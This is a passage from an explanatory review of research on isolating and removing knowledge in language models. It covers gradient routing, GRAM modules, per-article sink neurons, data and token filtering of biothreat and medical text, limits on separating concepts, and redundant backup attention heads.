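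The second experiment used real labels with natural errors. Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on the English Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. Wikipedia's own classifier supplied the labels, but an article about a drug or a volcano can contain some biology without being labeled as biology. The researchers therefore compared masking with two filters, a weak one that removed only biology articles and a strict one that also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

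To compare the models, they calculated how much less compute an ordinary model would need to predict each subject equally well. A high percentage means that the model is poor at the subject:

| Method | Biology | Related subjects | General subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |

The filtered models did better than an ordinary model on general subjects because the training time saved on biology went to text about other subjects. Masking removed at least as much biology as the strict filter and kept much more of the related subjects. It is hard to do this by choosing which articles to train on, because unwanted biology and wanted chemistry often appear on the same page.

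These figures describe the model after deletion, but it was already 85% behind on biology before deletion, so much of the biology was missing because the model had never learned it. A compartment that holds so little isn't a convincing example of a separate skill. When Shilov and colleagues reserved 256 neurons and let biology articles update some of the shared weights, the gap was 30% before deletion and 88% after. This model had learned a fair amount of biology and lost most of it when they deleted the reserved weights, though not quite as much as with the stricter masks.

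### How much leaks out?

Shilov and colleagues also measured how much a model learns outside the reserved weights from unlabelled text. In one test with the bilingual stories, 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, was unlabelled. After the reserved weights were deleted, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on all the English stories and only 965,000 Spanish tokens. By this measure, about 0.7% of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked into the rest of the network. With filtering, the figure is 100% by definition, because the network learns normally from whatever the filter misses.

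In this model, leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% as long as no more than 40% of the Spanish text was unlabelled. Smaller models leaked more. The true figures may be somewhat higher, because deleting weights can make a model assign extremely low probabilities to Spanish words, which makes its Spanish look worse than it is. The researchers corrected for this elsewhere but not in this test.

They also tested the explanation for absorption by measuring how strongly Spanish and English text would change each part of the network without masks. Relative to the size of the weights, Spanish mostly changed the reserved weights and English mostly changed the others. A simple calculation suggests why. The gradient for a weight leading out of a neuron is the neuron's activation multiplied by the error signal at the other end. The largest share of any new learning about Spanish therefore occurs in neurons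 that already respond to Spanish, which tends to reinforce the separation.

The result was weaker for the shared weights, which received gradients of similar size from both languages. This seems to conflict with the low leakage. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the gradients' directions matter as well as their sizes. Absorption clearly happens in these models, but gradient sizes explain only part of it.

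Retraining also tests whether a topic was removed, since one that was only suppressed should come back quickly. The Wikipedia model needed about seven times as much retraining to recover its biology as a model treated with RMU, and about as much as one trained with the strict filter. However, when the researchers compared models with equal general knowledge, its biology improved faster early in retraining than the weakly filtered model's did. They think some of the biology was only superficially removed.

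### A removable module for each topic

These experiments removed one topic from each model. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) introduces GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), a method meant to let an operator switch several topics on and off independently in a single model.

GRAM adds a small group of neurons for each topic to every MLP layer of a transformer. The layer's output is the sum of its active parts:

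h_out = E₁(h) + Σ mᵢEᵢ(h)

E₁ is the large shared part, which is always active. Each Eᵢ is the module for one topic, and mᵢ is 1 if that module is on and 0 if it is off. The common mixture-of-experts design also divides layers into parts, but the network learns which parts to use. In GRAM, the text's labels determine which modules are on during training, and the operator chooses afterwards.

When the model trains on virology text, the shared weights and the virology module make the prediction together. This training always updates the module but only sometimes updates the shared weights. When the model trains on general text, the program sometimes switches on a random module so that the shared weights learn to work both with and without modules.

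Both of these settings involve compromises. In tests on children's stories, Roland and colleagues varied how often the shared weights learned from the special topics. More frequent learning made the model better at everything, including topics whose modules were switched off. If a module was never active during training on general text, the model handled general text worse with that module on. If it was always active, the shared weights came to depend on it and did badly alone.

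The main experiments used intermediate settings. In the largest, the shared weights learned from half of the virology batches, so the method steers virology knowledge towards its module without keeping it out of the rest of the network.

### What a compute ratio measures

Roland and colleagues report their results as compute ratios, which work like the "share of original training" used for the decomposed language model. They train an ordinary model on all the data, then measure what fraction of that training it needed to match the evaluated model's loss on a topic. For example, if the ordinary model trains for 100,000 steps and reaches a loss of 3.0 on virology after 50,000, a model with a final virology loss of 3.0 has a compute ratio of 0.5.

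A ratio of 0.5 doesn't mean half the knowledge is gone, since the last small improvements in loss take much of the training. We should compare the result with a filtered model rather than expect removal to bring the ratio down to zero. A model that has never seen a story about aliens can still predict most of the words in one, because most of them are ordinary words in ordinary sentences.

### Aliens and deadlines

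The first test used a 26-million-parameter model and two million short stories on 48 topics. Four topics, including alien encounters and deadlines, had their own modules. For comparison, Roland and colleagues trained five filtered models, one without any of the four topics and four with one topic each. They also tested MaxEnt, an unlearning method that trains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible about unwanted text, and LoRA adapters. For the adapters, they first trained a model without the four topics, then froze it and trained a small set of extra weights for each topic. The average compute ratios were:

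| Method | Other 44 topics | Topics switched on | Topics switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| LoRA | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 |

One GRAM model came close to matching five filtered models. LoRA had the lowest figure for the removed topics, but it was clearly worse at the other 44 topics. After a little retraining, the MaxEnt model was almost as good at the removed topics as an ordinary model, while the GRAM and filtered models recovered only slightly. DEMix scored about 0.2 even on the topics it was supposed to keep. It has no large shared part, so each module had to learn basic English from a small share of the stories.

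One test story began with a boy called Samuel waking to a strange whirring sound outside his home. With the alien module on, the model continued the story with a small glowing alien in the yard. With the module off, it could still write a story, but one without aliens, in which Samuel looked out of the window and saw tiny robots working in the fields.

The separation also held when Roland and colleagues increased the number of modules from 4 to 20. The removed topics became slightly easier for the model to predict, probably because each module had less text to learn from.

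### Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp

The second, more realistic test trained an 800-million-parameter model on about 16 billion tokens of web text, scientific papers and computer code, plus about 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, an uncommon programming language that stood in for specialist code. Each module was a tenth as wide as the shared part of its layer.

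GRAM again performed about as well as filtering on both kept and removed subjects, and its predictions of general text remained close to an ordinary model's. MaxEnt's removal was again mostly reversible. Training with GRAM took as much compute as training one ordinary model, while filtering needed a full training run for each of the five configurations.

Switching off a module mostly harmed the model's predictions of specialist words. In a sentence about the herpes virus, the model became worse at predicting words such as "latency" and "viral" but not the grammatical words between them. Such sentences are weaker evidence than the averages because the researchers chose them as illustrations. When the researchers gradually raised a module's strength from zero to one, performance on its subject rose steadily to about the level of an ordinary model, and performance on general text stayed the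 same.

LoRA did about as well as GRAM in this test. This isn't surprising, because freezing a model that has never seen virology and then training an adapter on virology also confines the subject to chosen weights. When Roland and colleagues tried both adapters and modules with both training procedures, the results depended on the procedure, not the shape of the extra weights. LoRA and GRAM differed more clearly in two other tests.

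In one test, Roland and colleagues switched on all four modules together, which had never happened during training. GRAM did as well on virology as it did with the virology module alone. Four GRAM modules can therefore give 16 different models from one training run, by switching each one on or off. With all four LoRA adapters active, performance fell on every subject. The researchers don't have a clear account of why GRAM is better at this. One possibility is that its shared weights were trained with unrelated modules switched on, whereas the frozen model under the LoRA adapters was not.

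In the other, they removed the labels from half of the training data for a 400-million-parameter model. Filtering and LoRA treated the unlabelled text as general text, while GRAM kept every module active and trained all the weights on it. After the researchers switched off the special subjects, the compute ratio for those subjects was 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with each of the other methods. GRAM's ratio for general text was slightly lower, at 0.96 against 0.99. Absorption would explain this result well, but the researchers haven't tested that directly.

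Labels in this test were missing at random, which probably makes absorption easier. A real classifier tends to miss unusual texts, which may not resemble anything the module has learned. Roland and colleagues list such errors as a question for further work.

### From 50 million to 5 billion parameters

To check whether the results held for larger models, Roland and colleagues repeated the second test at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, with more training data for the larger models. GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering at every size. With all three methods, as size increased, performance on the removed subjects fell further behind that of an ordinary model, and the subjects became harder to recover by retraining.

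The researchers think this is because small models mostly learn general features of language, which carry over to any subject. Larger models learn more that is specific to virology, so they lose more when that knowledge is removed. This loss is measured against an ordinary model of the same size. In absolute terms, the larger models were still better at the removed subjects than the smaller ones.

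The results for the largest models are less certain. Roland and colleagues trained only one model per method at 2 billion and 5 billion parameters, and the 5-billion-parameter GRAM model was suspiciously good at virology with its module on. They trace this to a change in how the training program combined gradients, which made a setting chosen for the smaller models too strong. This has little effect on the conclusion about removal, but nobody has yet measured exactly how a well-tuned GRAM model of that size performs.

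These results all measure how well a model predicts text, which Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* points out isn't the same as performance on practical tasks. A model with a high loss on virology papers might still answer some useful questions about viruses, and a small increase in loss on general text might hide a larger problem elsewhere. Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, hasn't used GRAM in its production models. Nobody knows whether the separation would survive the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Some capabilities may also be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them.

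### Six million separate articles

GRAM needs a new module for every topic, which would be impractical for millions of separate items. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) avoid this in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* by letting the items share neurons. They trained a one-billion-parameter model on about six million Wikipedia articles so that each article could be removed separately. They call such models NULLs.

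Each MLP layer has 500 shared neurons, which are always active, and a pool of 8,000 others called sinks. A random number generator seeded with an article's title picks 100 sinks for that article, so the same title always gives the same 100. While the model trains on an article, only the shared neurons and that article's sinks are active.

Two articles share 1.25 sinks on average (100 × 100/8,000), but each sink serves one article in 80, or about 75,000 articles. These neurons are extremely polysemantic by ordinary standards, and because they are chosen at random, the articles that share one are usually unrelated.

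Unlike gradient routing, this method lets the shared neurons learn from every article. Ghosal and colleagues attribute the separation to interference. In the shared neurons, updates from other articles tend to disturb a fact that appears in only one. That article's sinks receive far fewer unrelated updates, so they learn the fact first. The model's error on the fact then disappears, so training no longer pushes the shared neurons to learn it. Repetition reinforces facts that appear in many articles, so the shared neurons learn them.

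The researchers tested the model's memory of an article by asking it to fill in blanks in the article's sentences and comparing the probabilities it gave to the right answer and to plausible wrong ones. They removed an article by switching off its sinks and switching on those of the most similar article. The model then lost most of the facts that appeared only in the removed article and kept those that appeared elsewhere too. It kept some facts that no other article stated, but a model retrained without the article could also predict these, presumably by inferring them from related facts. Standard unlearning methods, applied to single articles, removed related facts as quickly as the targeted ones.

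They found the same pattern with a larger target when they trained another model on web text and the seven Harry Potter books, with one set of sinks for the books. Given the first words of the series, the model wrote about Hogwarts and Dudley with those sinks on, and about a city council meeting with them off. With the sinks off, it resisted retraining about as well as a model that had never seen the books.

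The separation did little measurable harm to the model's performance. On four standard tests of language and reasoning, the model averaged 56.0%, compared with 55.5% for an ordinary model with the same number of parameters. But both scores are low, so the tests might not reveal damage to more advanced abilities.

A bigger limitation is that somebody has to define the items before training. The model can forget an article, but not a person who appears in a thousand articles, unless that person was one of the items. Permanently deleting an item is also harder than switching off its sinks. Setting an article's 100 sinks to zero would remove only about one sink from every other article, but after 80 such deletions, only about 37% of the pool would be left (0.9875⁸⁰). Ghosal and colleagues mention permanent deletion as an option, but they only tested switching the sinks off.

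### From built-in separation to ordinary networks

These experiments show that a network trained by gradient descent can hold a concept as a separate part. A GRAM module has identifiable content, persists while the model is doing something else, and can be switched off with little effect on other subjects. An engineer chose its location, but training set its weights. Inside the module, virology is still spread over 640 neurons in each of 24 layers.

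Ramsey and colleagues could reply that their 1990 argument was about networks that store information in a widely distributed way, and that a network with a virology module isn't one of them. That reply is less convincing for the Wikipedia model, in which each sink helps to store tens of thousands of unrelated articles. The model's behaviour is also fairly close to the story of Henry's forgotten keys, because it can lose what it learned from one article and keep closely related facts. However, it loses an article's worth of facts at a time rather than a single belief.

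GRAM's modules exist because somebody labelled the text and controlled which weights learned from it, so these results don't show that ordinary training produces separate parts. Such parts may also form when nobody assigns them, but the evidence for that has to come from networks trained in the ordinary way.

Experiments with built-in separation can still help with that question. *Selective modularity* suggests treating them as an upper limit: if researchers can't separate two capabilities even when they try to during training, an ordinary network is unlikely to have separated them by chance. Success would show only that searching for a separation in an ordinary network isn't hopeless. The limit also depends on the method, since Shilov and colleagues achieved a cleaner separation than the original form of gradient routing just by masking different gradients.

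## Which concepts resist separation, and why?

If two concepts stay mixed even in a network trained to separate them, the cause may be the concepts or the data rather than the training method. The concepts may always occur together, the data may fit several ways of dividing them, one concept may depend on the other, or the network may have several copies of the concept an engineer wants to delete. No method can overcome perfect co-occurrence or ambiguous data without new information, so these are limits in principle. Dependence is a limit in principle only when a skill has no part of its own, and extra copies are a practical problem.

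### Concepts that always occur together

Suppose we train a network to output 1 for pictures that contain a cow and 0 for all others. Its input c is 1 if there is a cow, its input g is 1 if there is grass, and both are 0 otherwise. It outputs uc + vg, where u and v are learned weights. In the training pictures, cows and grass always appear together, so c always equals g and only the sum u + v affects the output. The weights (1, 0) detect cows and (0, 1) detect grass, but both give the correct output for every training picture, as does any other pair that adds up to 1.

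Gradient descent that starts from zero gives both weights the same gradient at every step, so it ends at (½, ½). Labels for cows and grass don't help, because the two lists of labels are identical. Gradient routing would also fail, because it would send the same pictures to both compartments. Some other method might choose (1, 0), but the data couldn't confirm that choice.

Now suppose the concepts part in 1% of 1,000 pictures, so that 990 show cows on grass and ten show grass alone. If each picture's loss is half its squared error, the average loss is

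0.99 × ½(1 − u − v)² + 0.01 × ½v².

Once the weights add up to 1, the 990 pictures contribute no gradient, so all of the remaining gradient comes from the other ten. At (½, ½) the loss has already fallen from 0.495 to 0.00125, so training could easily stop there. If it continues, progress is slow because the loss curves about 400 times more steeply in the direction that mostly changes the sum of the weights than in the direction that mostly shifts weight from grass to cow.

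A few labeling errors can also obscure the evidence. If 1% of the grass labels are wrong, about ten of the 990 cows on grass will be labeled as standing on something else, so there will be as many false examples of cows without grass as real ones.

To find out whether co-occurrence is the obstacle, researchers can count how often each concept appears without the other in the training data, then test the network on inputs that contain only one of them. If it is, the remedy is different data, such as minimal pairs. Giving the ten meadow pictures more weight would speed up training, but the network might memorise them.

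For some pairs of concepts, no data can show one without the other. Every polygon with three sides has three angles, so no drawing of a polygon could show whether a network represents the sides or the angles. Other concepts are linked in only one direction. Scarlet is a shade of red, so a network could lose "scarlet" and keep "red", but not the reverse.

### Data that fits several divisions equally well

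Concepts that vary independently can also be impossible to tell apart if nobody labels them. Imagine pictures of a shape whose size and brightness vary independently. Let z₁ be the size and z₂ the brightness, each measured from its average and scaled so that it follows the standard normal (Gaussian) distribution. Their joint density is

(1/2π) exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2).

We can describe the same pictures with two other numbers:

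w₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2

w₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

Because w₁² + w₂² = z₁² + z₂², w₁ and w₂ have exactly the same joint density as z₁ and z₂, and are also independent of each other. A program that draws w₁ and w₂ at random and then calculates size and brightness from them will produce each picture as often as a program that draws size and brightness directly. The pictures alone therefore give no reason to prefer size and brightness to their sum and difference. But a representation that separates one pair mixes the other, since changing w₁ alone changes both size and brightness.

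*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved that this problem isn't special to Gaussians. For any two or more independent factors with a probability density, infinitely many transformations leave their distribution unchanged but make every new factor depend on every old one. We can construct one by stretching each factor until it is Gaussian, rotating, and then undoing the stretching. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that even infinitely many unlabelled examples would not help.

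The proof leaves open the possibility that methods succeed in practice because real data has some helpful structure. To test this, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven sets of images whose true factors they knew. The random starting point and the training settings affected how well a model separated the factors more than the choice of method did. Some models separated them well, but the researchers found no way to pick out those models without labels, even when they reused settings that had worked on other images.

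Additional assumptions can leave only one set of concepts that explains a network's activations. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026) treats the activations as produced by mixing unknown concepts in an unknown way. One set of assumptions restricts how the concepts vary, and another restricts how they mix. An ambiguity remains only if it is compatible with both.

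For example, assume that the concepts are independent and the mixing is linear. This still leaves every rotation possible if the concepts are Gaussian. If at most one of them is Gaussian, only their order and signs remain unknown. To see why, suppose that size and brightness are spread evenly over a square. Rotating the square by 45 degrees gives a diamond, in which an extreme value of w₁ forces w₂ to be near zero. The rotated factors are no longer independent, so we can tell that they are the wrong ones. (The theorem still provides other transformations that keep the square intact, but they are nonlinear, and the assumption of linear mixing excludes them.)

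Sparsity can also leave only one possible set of concept directions. Suppose that at most s concepts are active at once, the mixing is linear, and any group of up to 2s directions is linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. Squires and Ravikumar show that the activations then determine every concept's direction, up to order and scale. The layer that represented French, chess and rain meets this condition if each text has only one topic, because the activations then lie on three lines, visible in a plot. If two topics can occur together, the activations fill the plane, and other sets of three directions could fit them equally well.

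Ordinary sparse autoencoders encourage sparsity but don't enforce the condition on the directions, so they lack that guarantee. This may be one reason why autoencoders with different random starts learn different lists. Such disagreement between equally good solutions is the main sign of this obstacle. Agreement between runs is weaker evidence of its absence, because every run may share the same bias.

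Labels remove the ambiguity, and so do interventions that change one factor at a time. A few pictures labeled "large" or "small" are enough to rule out "size plus brightness". Squires and Ravikumar also count the labels of a later task as weak supervision, and a language model has many such labels because it must predict the next word.

The theorem limits what anyone can infer from unlabelled data, so it doesn't show that trained networks lack separate parts. Researchers who study a trained network also have its weights, and they can delete a direction and see what stops working.

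### Skills that depend on each other

Long multiplication uses addition. If a network multiplies this way, deleting the part that adds will also stop it from multiplying, however precisely an engineer locates that part. But the network can lose the steps specific to multiplication and still add. So when one ability depends on another, there can often be a single dissociation but not a double one.

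When two skills share part of a network and each also has a part of its own, deleting a skill's own part disables only that skill. But the shared part remains and makes the lost skill easier to relearn. Deleting the shared part too would remove that advantage but would damage the other skill.

Filtering the training data shows how much real topics depend on each other, since a filtered model has never learned the unwanted topic. O’Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters after removing documents related to biological threats. The strict filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, which was 8% to 9% of the documents. The mixed filter was equally strict for most of the training, but in the final stage a classifier could rescue documents that were harmless in context. The researchers then tested the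 models on threat-related biology and on general knowledge, including MMLU, an exam with 57 subjects:

| Filter | Threat-related, multiple choice | Threat-related, options hidden | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Strict | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Mixed | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |

When the options were hidden, both filtered models did about as well as random guessing (25%). The strict filter lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points, and the mixed filter barely changed it. Each result comes from a single model, so differences of a point or two may be noise. The loss in biology could also be larger than the MMLU average shows, because biology accounts for only a few of the subjects. Still, most of the general knowledge in these tests evidently doesn't depend on the removed text.

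The filtered models lacked facts about dangerous biology, but they answered questions well when the researchers supplied a passage that contained the answer. Reading a passage about a virus draws on skills that the models also learn from harmless text, so a filter for dangerous biology can't remove those skills.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is why filtering works better for scientific knowledge than for tendencies such as toxicity. A model can't guess a precise laboratory fact it has never read, but it can write an insult with words it learned elsewhere.

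Some damage that looks like dependence between concepts comes from imprecise filtering. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to remove medicine and keep biology. One document in their data is about hydroponic farming but mentions E. coli and salmonella. A document filter has to keep or discard all of it, whereas a token filter can remove just a few words. At every level of medical knowledge loss they tested, models trained with token filtering were better at biology than those trained with document filtering.

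Token filtering also removed more medical knowledge than document filtering. An ordinary model needed only about 1/7,000 of the training compute to match the medical predictions of the largest token-filtered model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. The token-filtered model scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. It was slightly worse than an ordinary model at biology and no worse at other subjects.

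The remaining loss in biology could come from biology's dependence on medicine or from mistakes the classifier still makes. More precise filters could help distinguish these explanations. If the damage to biology keeps shrinking as the filter improves, the two subjects were mixed in the text. If it levels off above zero, biology probably uses something that models learn from medicine.

Their experiments also show that a topic can remain detectable in a model that has lost the knowledge about it. A linear probe could distinguish medical from non-medical words in the filtered models almost as well as in ordinary ones. It did much worse at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. Rathi and Radford think the models had learned to recognise unfamiliar words, which requires no medical knowledge.

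In the hardest cases, the unwanted skill may not have its own part of the network. Anthropic warned in 2026 that it may be impossible to cleanly separate certain dual-use capabilities (those useful for both good and harm) from general knowledge. This is a conjecture, not an experimental result, but it is plausible. Finding a flaw in a program is the same task whether the person asking wants to repair the program or attack it. If the two uses differ only in the person's intention, the model contains no separate skill to delete.

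A simple test of whether two skills can be separated is to train a model only on the skill that should remain and see whether it also acquires the unwanted one. For example, an autoencoder trained only on the digits 0 to 4 could also encode 5 to 9. More labels would not have changed that result, but a different training method did by giving each group of digits its own half of the code. In general, a network can keep two skills separate by learning their shared part twice. This takes extra neurons and training, and it cannot help when the two skills are identical.

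### Spare copies and compensation

A network that stores a concept twice can lose one copy without any visible effect. Let p and q be two units that both detect the concept, and let n be a unit that nothing depends on. The network's output is

y = p + (1 − p)q + 0 × n.

When all three units have an activation of 1, the output is 1. Deleting p leaves it at 1, because q alone is enough to keep it there. Deleting only q or only n also leaves it at 1, so testing the units one at a time would suggest that none of them matters. Gradients don't help either, because a small change to any single unit doesn't affect the output. But if we delete p first, deleting q reduces the output to 0, while deleting n still changes nothing.

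In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove more generally that a dormant backup can look exactly like an irrelevant part in every test of single parts of the intact network. They therefore measure the effect of deleting each part both in the intact network and after removing the parts that normally do the job. Parts whose deletion has a larger effect in the second case are likely backups.

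The main example is a well-studied mechanism in GPT-2. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Three attention heads do most of the copying of this name to the output. Deleting all three reduces the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" only from 2.57 to 2.29, because the contribution of eight backup heads rises from 0.57 to 1.68. Deleting the three heads and the eight backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

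The two-stage test ranked a known backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best test of the intact model. When the researchers instead began by removing three other heads that caused similar damage, the two-stage test's figure fell to 40%, so the backups were responding to the loss of the original heads in particular. The evidence from other mechanisms is weaker. The scores agreed with a separate measure of compensation in 11 of 12 cases, but the average correlation was only 0.12.

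*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that such parts were already active and working against the main signal, rather than serving as backups. Suppose the main part adds 10 to the score of the right answer, and another part adds 2 minus 0.3 times the main part's contribution, which is 2 − 0.3 × 10 = −1. The total is 9. If we delete the main part, the other part's contribution rises to 2, so the total falls by 7 instead of 10. The other part looks like a backup, although it has followed the same rule throughout.

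To test this, Ahmad and colleagues asked four language models whether statements were true or false. They varied the signal from the one or two neurons that mattered most for the answer, moving it between its normal value and the value for the opposite answer instead of simply deleting the neurons. Of 81 neurons and other directions that could respond, 68 changed roughly in proportion to the signal, and 52 of these opposed it. In GPT-2, seven of the ten heads they could test also changed roughly in proportion to the main signal, and all seven opposed it. These results cover only two narrow tasks, but they show that a rise after ablation doesn't prove that a network has a second copy.

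In our example, the other part still contributes 2 without the main signal, so that contribution must come from somewhere else. If it were zero, removing the main part would remove the answer completely. In GPT-2, 89% of the preference for "Mary" survived the loss of the three heads. Whatever the mechanism, deleting those heads would be a poor way to erase the model's information about whom John gave the drink to.

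Both effects may occur together. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026), researchers removed ten heads that retrieve information from a 410-million-parameter model, one at a time. As they did so, the backup heads responded more strongly, while the heads that normally suppress copying became less and less active. By the tenth removal, the suppression was almost gone.

Redundancy also explains why a subspace or module can appear to isolate a concept when the network holds other copies of it. One subspace of BERT's activations predicted gender almost perfectly, but the remaining activations did too after researchers deleted that subspace. Researchers can check for other copies by repeating the search after each deletion, deleting suspected copies together, and retraining the network briefly to see whether the concept returns unusually fast.

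Circuit breaking trains a finished model to scramble its activations on an unwanted topic. In O'Brien and colleagues' retraining check, it quickly stopped working after further training on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biological threats. Those articles could hardly have taught the model about biological threats, so it must have kept that knowledge after circuit breaking. The filtered models learned nothing about the topic from the same articles, and they resisted 10,000 steps of training on text about biological threats.

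Rathi and Radford found a similar difference for medicine. Their largest model needed 13 times as much retraining to recover after token filtering as after RMU, the unlearning method that corrupts internal representations. Labels help with redundancy mainly if researchers use them before or during training to stop copies from forming outside the intended place. In a finished network, labels make it easier to recognise a copy, but researchers still have to find every copy.
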